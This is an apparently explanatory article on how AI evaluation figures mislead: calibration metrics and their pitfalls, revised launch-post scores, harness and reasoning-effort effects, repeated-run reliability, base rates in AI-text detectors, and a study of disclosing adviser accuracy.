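| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
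| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

Astra goes from last of these three to first. The penalty also differs between versions of the test, from 1.47 points per 500 characters on the version for clinicians to 3.92 on the hard one. Astra leads on the clinicians' version with or without the adjustment, so that result is more robust.

The adjustment also has drawbacks. A response loses points for length if it needs an extra 500 characters to warn about a drug interaction, and gains some for brevity if it omits the warning. OpenAI also doesn't tell the models about the length penalty in their prompts, so they can't weigh an extra sentence against the penalty, as they could under an open rubric. But because OpenAI publishes the raw scores and average lengths, readers who disagree with its penalty can try another. Astra beats GPT-5.5 on HealthBench at any penalty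 above about 1.4 points per 500 characters, which is less than half of OpenAI's penalty.

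## How is calibration measured, and can one number report it?

To measure calibration, a tester needs to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was correct. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of measuring confidence in medical consultations and sorts them into three families: asking the model how confident it is, reading its internal probabilities, and checking whether repeated answers agree.

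### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, for example, asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. This method works with any chatbot and measures a confidence that a user could see. But many models give high numbers whatever the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right.

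The second method uses the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "C", the tester can read off the probability of "C". For longer answers, the tester combines the probabilities of all the tokens. However, these probabilities measure how likely the text is to come next, not how likely it is to be true. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models reason in writing before they answered. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, a final "C" becomes very likely even if C is wrong. Some companies also don't release these probabilities.

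The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) objects that if a model answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" eight times out of ten, this method would give the wrong answer a confidence of 80 percent. Ten answers also cost about ten times as much as one.

The methods can give different results even for identical answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities for five open models on four sets of questions. They measured each answer's token probability twice, first after the question alone and then after the prompt used to get the model's guess and stated probability. The average token probability rose from 15 to 73 percent for the same answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed which method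 looked better calibrated.

A developer should therefore test the confidence its product shows to users. It should also disclose how it treated answers without a usable confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted these as random guesses at 25 percent, because leaving them out would favor models that refuse hard questions. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced their set of law-school logic questions from 230 to 86. If the excluded questions were harder than average, the published results overstate the models' performance.

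### From a diagram to a single number

Suppose a system answers 300 questions and states a confidence of either 90 or 60 percent:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | 95% interval for share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 74–85% |
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 55–74% |

A reliability diagram is a graph of this table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that were right on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the 90 percent answers is below the diagonal, so the system was overconfident on them, and the point for the 60 percent answers is slightly above it. That second gap may be due to chance, since 60 percent is within the interval. If a system states many different confidences, the tester sorts the answers into groups, such as 80 to 90 percent, and plots the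 averages for each group.

Expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers:

(200/300) × 0.10 + (100/300) × 0.05 = 0.083

This calculation ignores the direction of the gaps. The system's average confidence is 80 percent and its accuracy is 75 percent, so it is overconfident by 5 points overall. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard uses a variant that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. This variant would give 0.087 here.

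If the system had stated 75 percent on every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its users would be worse off. A user with time to check 100 of the 300 answers could check the ones stated at 60 percent and find 35 errors. If every answer were stated at 75 percent, she would have to choose at random and would find about 25.

For the Brier score, the tester averages squared gaps over individual answers instead of groups:

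(160 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9² + 65 × 0.4² + 35 × 0.6²)/300 = 0.19

A system can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its confidence. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. But stating 75 percent every time gives 0.1875, slightly better than 0.19. We can see why by splitting the score into three parts:

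Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy, which is (2/3) × 0.1² + (1/3) × 0.05², or 0.0075. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 75 percent, which is (2/3) × 0.05² + (1/3) × 0.1², or 0.005. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The split into these three parts is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence.

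| | States 90% or 60% | Always states 75% | Corrected to 80% or 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.0075 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.1875 | 0.1825 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the effect of using the results to replace "90 percent" with 80 and "60 percent" with 65. The corrected system beats the other two. Anyone with the record can correct miscalibration this way, at least for similar questions, but if a system always states 75 percent, nobody can tell from its stated confidence which answers are more likely to be right.

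ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts about open mathematical problems are a real example of bad calibration with some useful information in it. Khaitan and colleagues report these results for the 87 problems that remained after an audit:

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
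| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's predicted chance of settling a problem averaged 62 percent, but it settled only 10 percent of them. Its expected calibration error was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50 percent every time. Based on the table, miscalibration accounts for about 0.27 of the 0.351. The selection of problems may have increased the miscalibration, because the model chose problems to which it had assigned high chances of success, which favours those it had overrated.

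Khaitan and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the probabilities ranked the problems. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if confidence perfectly separates successes from failures. The model scored 0.714, compared with 0.59 for the system with 300 answers.

### How groups and small samples change the result

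Testers can get different calibration errors from the same answers by grouping them differently. If the 90 and 60 percent answers go into one wide group, the underconfidence cancels part of the overconfidence and the error falls from 0.083 to 0.05. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a group contains scores of 0.35 and 0.65 and the true chance is 0.5 for both. The calibration error is zero, although every score is off by 0.15.

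Narrow groups avoid this problem but may contain very few answers. On the clean version of the test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Claude Fable 5 gave only one answer with a confidence below 60 percent. That answer had a stated confidence of 40 percent and was correct, so its group shows a gap of 60 points. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers fall in the group from 90 to 100 percent, so its diagram shows little more than a single point.

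Chance also tends to raise the measured calibration error, because gaps in either direction add to it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 200 answers, spread evenly over ten groups with confidences from 5 to 95 percent. Its error will average about 0.07, compared with about 0.02 if it gives 2,000 answers. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this kind of bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 200 questions, so chance may account for a good part of the errors of 0.07 to 0.09 they report for the best models.

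Grouping answers only by stated confidence can hide miscalibration on particular topics, and collecting more data won't reveal it. Suppose a system states 80 percent confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so its calibration error is zero. If 900 of the questions are about general knowledge and it gets 747 of them (83 percent) right, it is slightly underconfident on that topic. It got only 53 of the other 100 right. If those are about drug doses, patients are using a system that is overconfident by 27 points on that topic.

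### Proposed replacements

One proposal is to put the same number of answers in each group instead of using groups of equal width. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that this gave more accurate estimates in every version it tested. Equal-sized groups suit language models less well when the models repeat a few round confidence levels, because there is no sensible way to divide 200 answers that all have a confidence of 90 percent. The same paper tests two further corrections. One works better for perfectly calibrated models and the other for miscalibrated ones, so a tester who doesn't yet know which kind she has can't easily choose between them.

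Other methods replace the groups with a smooth curve. The tester must then choose how much to smooth instead of how many groups to use, as *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) points out. These choices may matter less than how the tester obtains the confidence. In Kim and Kang's experiment, switching between formulas for calibration error changed the difference between stated confidence and token probability by 0.005 to 0.027 on average, while changing the text before the answer changed it by 0.287.

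MacroCE, one of the alternatives described in *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), needs no groups. The tester averages the gap between confidence and 100 percent on the right answers, and between confidence and zero on the wrong ones, then takes the mean of the two averages. The system with 300 answers scores 0.47 and always stating 75 percent scores 0.50, so MacroCE favours the more informative system. But that system's score would fall to 0.41 if it stated 100 percent instead of 90 and zero instead of 60, even though 65 percent of the answers in the second group are right. Training a model to do well on MacroCE would therefore make its confidence less well calibrated.

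The Brier score doesn't require grouping answers by confidence, and it rewards honest reports of confidence, but it also depends on accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that expected calibration error does too. If two models state 90 percent confidence in every answer, and one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.30, even though they express confidence identically. Yang and colleagues propose three methods for comparing models at equal accuracy. In 120 comparisons of open models, at least one method reversed the original ranking 72 percent of the time, though using three methods gives more chances for a reversal.

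Researchers who want to know whether a model is good at recognising its own mistakes need some correction of this kind, but buyers mostly don't. The recommended method gives a stronger model's wrong answers extra weight until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. If we used it to match the system with 300 answers to a rival with 50 percent accuracy, only 57 percent of the system's "90 percent" answers would count as right, even though users would still find that 80 percent of them were right.

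### How well calibrated are current models?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran their 200 questions three times on each model in a study from July 2026. Their results include:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
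| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

A different participant ranks first in each column. Claude and Gemini tie on the Brier score because Gemini's higher accuracy makes up for its worse calibration. Gemini's smoothed calibration error is 0.115, compared with 0.059 for Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books. Flash-Lite was also one of the newest models in the study, so newer models aren't always better calibrated. The study included none of today's leading models.

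Results on Humanity's Last Exam look much worse. Contributors to that test could submit a question only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. When the test came out in 2025, Scale Labs found calibration errors above 80 percent and accuracy below 10 percent. The leading model on its leaderboard now has an accuracy of 54.8 percent and a calibration error of 39. But a model that always stated 90 percent confidence would cut its calibration error from 85 to 40 just by raising its accuracy from 5 to 50 percent, so the lower errors don't prove that models have become better at judging their own answers. The second and third models are a better comparison because their accuracies are almost equal, at 46.5 and 46.4 percent, and their calibration errors are 20 and 51.

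Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam and tested models on both versions. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on the full test, and from 74 to 45 on the revised items.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and published their plan in advance. The models' confidence averaged 88 percent and their accuracy 79 percent. They were overconfident on the law-school logic questions, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The nine-point gap between average confidence and accuracy therefore depends on how many hard and easy questions the researchers included.

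To study difficulty by itself, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and current age and asked them to predict the person's age at death. The models also had to state the chance that the prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supplied the true chances. For predictions within one year, the models stated 34.2 percent on average, while the true chance was 9.6 percent. For predictions within 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent, while the true chance was 92 percent. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but not by enough, a pattern that psychologists have long observed in people. A model that is overconfident on a hard test may therefore be less overconfident, or even underconfident, on everyday questions.

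### Effects of training

Training can damage calibration. GPT-4's calibration error, for example, rose about tenfold between its initial training and its release as an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers damage calibration because they train for accuracy and don't measure calibration. They also attribute some of the models' overconfidence to the chat format. Models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user.

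Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward them for correct answers. A lucky guess at 99 percent confidence gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models became more overconfident during this training, and that every base model it tested had a calibration error above 0.3 on mathematics. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests why more of this training wouldn't help. The models it studied gave their final answers a high probability in nearly every attempt, so there were hardly any well-calibrated attempts for the training to reinforce.

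*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward so that a model earns a point for a right answer but loses the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model's true chance of being right is q and it states p, its expected reward is q² − (p − q)², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating q as its confidence. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it substantially and kept accuracy high. This suggests that a model can be trained to reason without becoming overconfident.

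These findings may be compatible with Michael and colleagues' results, in which reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models on life-expectancy questions. The reasoning models' average calibration error was 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 54.2 and 52.8 percent, so accuracy can't explain the difference. But a model can work out a life expectancy step by step, which may not help it judge whether it has remembered a date correctly. The two groups also differ in more than their reasoning training, so Damani and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about the effect of training. The comparison between products is more relevant to someone choosing one.

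### Which figures to publish

No single number is enough, since a system can have zero calibration error even when its confidence is useless, and a Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. The most useful thing a developer could publish is the table behind the reliability diagram, with the number of answers and the number right at each level of confidence. Readers could then calculate margins of error, group the confidence levels differently and correct the stated confidence. The developer should provide separate tables for the main subjects and for easy and hard questions, and explain how it obtained the confidence and how it handled answers without one.

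A few summary figures would make the tables easier to compare. Average confidence minus accuracy shows whether a system is overconfident or underconfident overall, and AUROC shows how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is easier to interpret next to the score the system would get by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, such as 0.19 next to 0.1875. Expected calibration error is worth including for comparison with older results if the developer also discloses how it grouped the answers.

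An app has room for much less. A short statement would probably help users most if it covered the answers they are most likely to trust, for example, "The AI gives two-thirds of its answers with 90 percent confidence, and 80 percent of those answers are right."

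## How can an exact figure mislead its reader?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a blog post that included dozens of test results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune. In the first copy, from 2:23 pm New York time, Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2 percent. In a copy from 5:20 pm it was 2 percent, and by the next evening it was 4.2 percent again. OpenAI also changed other figures:

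| | First copy | Later that day | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4), Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4), GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Attacks on recent software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

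All five figures are back at their original values in the later version of OpenAI's post *GPT-6 Astra*. Someone who read the post early that evening would have concluded that Astra hallucinated about a fifth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than about a third as often, which is the ratio the original figures give.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. It explained that the 11.5 percent came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, but it gave no specific reason for halving the reported hallucination rate and then restoring it.

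Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were less charitable. They told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that "it's better for their marketing". They also complained that the system card had "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omitted even the number of items. If there were 100 items, the two rates would mean about four and two hallucinations, and chance could easily produce that difference. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 and 100, and something about the test must have changed.

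The revisions are weak evidence of manipulation, because OpenAI restored the worse hallucination rate and also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a health test. But OpenAI's explanation that noise caused the changes isn't reassuring, because if noise can move a result by a few points, a published rate of 4.2 percent is hard to tell from one of 2 or 6 percent.

Readers may also have misunderstood what the 4.2 percent measured. OpenAI lists the test under "Alignment" and says elsewhere in the post that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. That matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2, so the test probably counts false claims about what the model can do, rather than factual errors in general. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra had a 51 percent hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test,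 which uses a different denominator. Neither figure estimates how often a ChatGPT user will read a false statement.

### What a score depends on

Astra's most famous score was 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The organisation behind the test ran Astra with two different "harnesses". A harness is the software around a model, which supplies its tools and determines what it remembers between steps. With the standard harness, a model must choose which notes to carry forward. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

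| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9 percent figure is fair for a developer who plans to use OpenAI's features, which are open to any paying customer, but it is wrong for comparing models. OpenAI's post lists it in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which, as TNW points out, came from the standard harness. When both models use that harness, the comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now intends to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

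Harnesses also affect scores on ordinary programming tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software tasks. The model scored 45.9 percent with a standardised harness and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. Papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances, so a 9.5-point gap shows that changing the harness can easily affect a score more than changing the model.

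**Reasoning effort** can have an even larger effect. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one version of DeepSeek's model rose from 25.3 to 65.6 percent on a difficult mathematics test as the effort setting increased, while its score on an easier science test hardly changed. A customer who chooses a low setting to save money therefore can't assume that the advertised score applies, and can't estimate the difference without results for that setting.

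**The version tested** may also differ from the one people use. OpenAI warns in its post that its results come from a research environment or its developer interface, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. It adds in a footnote that the GPT-5.6 Sol in the table isn't quite the version used in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In a more serious case in 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version of Llama 4 instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

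A tester can also give the model **several attempts** at each task. On SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The higher figure is useful to someone who can check each attempt and discard the failures, but the lower one is more relevant to someone who asks once and can't check the answer.

An exact figure can mislead when it comes from the best of several complete runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 of 15 customer-service tasks in one run and 13 in another with identical settings. A developer could truthfully publish either 73 or 87 percent. Larger tests reduce this effect but don't remove it. If a system's true error rate is 4 percent and chance typically moves each run's result by about 0.9 points, the lowest error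 rate in five runs will be about 3 percent on average.

OpenAI states below its table that each score is the highest achieved at any effort level. The draft it sent to journalists listed 98.6 percent for ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published figure of 99.9 percent matches the result at high effort. The scores with OpenAI's features don't rise steadily with effort, so the highest of the six is probably partly due to luck.

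### Right on average or right every time

Even a representative score under the right settings is an average, and a user may need to know whether the system will succeed every time. Google DeepMind published a test of this, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). It uses 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every prompt six times.

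The first metric, pass@1, is ordinary accuracy, averaged over all the prompts. The second, "family pass^4", is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, 16 answers in total. To estimate it, the researchers consider every way of drawing four of the six answers to a prompt. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that all four drawn answers are right is

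C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. This works out as 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's score, and the published figure is the average over the 136 families.

Suppose a model gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right. Its accuracy on that family is 96 percent, but its family pass^4 is only 33 percent. This severity explains how small differences in accuracy become large ones:

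| Model | Single attempts (pass@1) | All 16 right (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models score 96 to 98 percent on single attempts, but average 85.8 percent when all 16 answers to a prompt must be right. If failures were independent and equally likely on every prompt, a model with 97 percent accuracy would get all 16 answers right on only about 61 percent of prompts. The models do better than that because their failures cluster on certain prompts.

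Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this clustering. Suppose two systems are both 97 percent accurate, but one always fails on the same 3 percent of tasks, while the other has a 3 percent chance of failing on any task. For a business that runs the same task every day, the first system would either always work or always fail, and a short trial would show which. The second would fail about once a month without warning, but taking the majority answer from three runs would remove most of the errors. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, real models fall about halfway between these extremes.

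They kept only prompts on which at least one earlier model had failed, so their test does not show how dependable models are in ordinary use. It also doesn't show that people are more dependable than models. Individuals working without tools got 90.8 percent of the original prompts right, a lower share than the leading models, and nobody asked them to repeat the tasks or try the variants.

### Why a 98 percent accurate detector can be wrong in most of its accusations

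Suppose a university buys a detector that catches 98 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 percent of human ones. Its accuracy is 98 percent, the figure that Workado advertised for its own detector. A lecturer who sees a flag will probably assume that there is a 98 percent chance the student cheated. In fact, the chance depends on how many students use AI. Out of 10,000 essays:

| Share written by AI | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are right |
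|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 490 | 190 | 72% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, and 98 percent accurate in all of them. But when only 1 percent of essays are AI-written, there are 9,900 human ones, and 2 percent of those is twice the number of AI essays it catches. If b is the share of essays written by AI, the share of flags that are right is

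0.98b/(0.98b + 0.02(1 − b))

If AI wrote 1 percent of the essays, the detector could flag only about one in 1,900 human essays for 95 percent of its accusations to be right. A buyer should therefore look at the rate of false flags before the accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to any system that looks for something rare, such as cancer in routine scans.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) discusses a detector that labels an essay "98% AI-generated". Most readers will take this as the probability that AI wrote the essay, but it might be the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a model's internal score rescaled to resemble a percentage. Even a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI essays would overstate the probability of AI authorship in a class where few students cheat.

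False flags also add up when people submit more than one text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays written before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely flagged an individual essay, but the rate per applicant was higher because applicants submit several essays. If errors are independent, the 2 percent rate in the example would give an honest applicant with four essays an almost 8 percent chance of at least one false flag.

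### Averages that hide weak subjects, languages and groups

The 2 percent is an average over writers, and some of them may face a much higher risk. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment that ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. People had written all the essays, but the detectors flagged an average of 61 percent as AI-generated. Those detectors are old, and a later study of a purpose-built detector found no such bias. But the problem remains for less common languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4 percent of human-written passages in Kazakh.

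Chatbots have similar gaps in what they know. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about all 54 African countries:

| Subject | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 96% |
| Politics | 642 | 98% |
| Official statistics | 5,358 | 26% |
| All | 6,689 | 40% |

The overall figure is low because four-fifths of the questions were about statistics, such as fertility and mortality rates. If the three subjects had counted equally, it would have been 73 percent. Both averages are correct, but neither is close to the model's accuracy on any one subject. Someone who tried the model on a few capitals and presidents would then trust its population figures far too much.

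The researchers also put 100 statistical questions to eight models in five languages, asking the same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. On average, the models got 50 percent right when the questions were in English and about the United States, but 11 percent when they were in Yorùbá and about Nigeria. These averages also hide differences between models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all their knowledge of Britain and the United States when the language changed, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. An AI model marked the answers, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers came from one survey report, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Afolabi and colleagues expect that looking up official tables would help, so a chatbot with web search may do better.

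Publishing a figure for every group only partly solves the problem, because small groups give imprecise results. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) warns that a comparison group of 30 people can't support a strong claim in either direction. If a system gets 27 of 30 cases right, its accuracy is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 97 percent. To make a claim about Yorùbá speakers, a developer has to collect enough questions from them, whatever their share of the traffic.

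### More decimals than the test can support

FrontierMath Tier 4 can't distinguish a score of 87.8 percent from 87.9, although OpenAI's use of one decimal place suggests that it can. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Tier 4 has 43 problems. Two are public, and results normally refer to the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 points. Four of the five scores in OpenAI's post match whole numbers of problems out of 41, and the fifth is off by only 0.1 points. Astra's 97.6 percent is 40 problems, and Fable 5.1's 87.8 percent is 36. A change of four problems accounts for the fall in Fable's score to 78 percent on launch day, which looked like a collapse.

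If we treat the 41 problems as a sample of similar ones, the 95 percent interval for Fable's score runs from about 74 to 95 percent. Even this interval doesn't account for mistakes in the test itself. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath as a whole. Any score published to one decimal place before then was based on a partly faulty test.

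OpenAI raised Astra's score on a coding test from 57.7 to 57.9 percent after the launch. A test would need about 230,000 independent tasks to bring its margin of error down to 0.2 points, the size of that change. Publishing the raw count, such as "36 of 41," next to a percentage would prevent much of the confusion that exact figures cause, because readers could see how small the test was.

### Is an imperfect figure better than none?

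Without published figures, buyers would have to rely on advertising and anecdotes, and most of the faults described here would be impossible to spot. Forlini could catch OpenAI's revisions only because OpenAI had published the numbers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly aims to identify the conditions under which a benchmark score can be interpreted, rather than to dismiss benchmarks.

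This reply is convincing when the reader wants to compare systems. Astra had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol in every version of OpenAI's post, and it beat Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with either harness. In Humanity's First Exam, ranking the 18 models by ordinary accuracy instead of the stricter metric would swap only two pairs of adjacent models. A buyer who used ordinary accuracy would nearly always choose the same model.

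That argument is much less convincing when someone acts on the figure itself. A company that lets a model work unsupervised because it is "97 percent accurate" may have been better off with no figure and a habit of checking. The essay detector's effect depends on what the lecturer does after a flag. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for using detectors responsibly instead of banning them, and the example partly supports this. If 1 percent of 10,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 296, including 98 of the 100 that AI wrote. A university could reasonably ask those 296 students to talk through their essays. If it failed them all, it would punish 198 honest students whom nobody would have suspected without the detector.

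## Do people use AI better when they are told how accurate it is?

In experiments, people tend to follow an AI system less once they learn that it is less accurate than they had assumed, but this does not always improve their decisions. An accuracy figure close to what they already expected makes little difference. Confidence levels shown beside individual answers also change what people do, and can improve or worsen their decisions depending on how well calibrated the levels are.

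The experiments measure trust, reliance and decision quality. Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as how often someone adopts the system's answer. Decision quality is the share of final decisions that are right. Any of these can change without the others. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), people played a drilling game with an assistant whose accuracy varied between players. The assistant's accuracy affected how closely they followed its suggestions more than it affected their stated willingness to accept its help. A finding that disclosure changed trust therefore doesn't show that people made better decisions.

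### Advisers that are right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of disclosure in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. They recruited 545 people in the United States to read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Each participant read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own guess or switch. They earned $3 if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

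The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, which was right on 56 percent of a larger set of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. About half the participants learned this number before they decided whether to switch. The others knew only that an AI had made the guesses.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess (hidden / disclosed) | Final accuracy (hidden / disclosed) | Change from first guesses, in points (hidden / disclosed) |
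|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% / 14% | 26% / 25% | −5 / +0.4 |
| 40% | 24% / 17% | 38% / 44% | −2 / +2 |
| 60% | 25% / 23% | 48% / 46% | about +10 / about +10 |

Telling people how accurate the advisers were reduced their reliance on the two weaker ones by seven or eight points but made no significant difference to their reliance on the best one. With the worst adviser, people who weren't told its accuracy ended up five points below their first guesses, while those who were told stayed level. With the best adviser, both groups gained about ten points.

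Participants' expectations explain most of this pattern. When asked how many of the AI's five guesses were right, people who hadn't seen its accuracy figure typically said three, whichever adviser they had. A disclosed accuracy of 60 percent therefore matched what people already expected, while 20 or 40 percent was lower than they expected. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked this question before people decided whether to switch. The answers were much the same, but being asked changed how people used the worst adviser.

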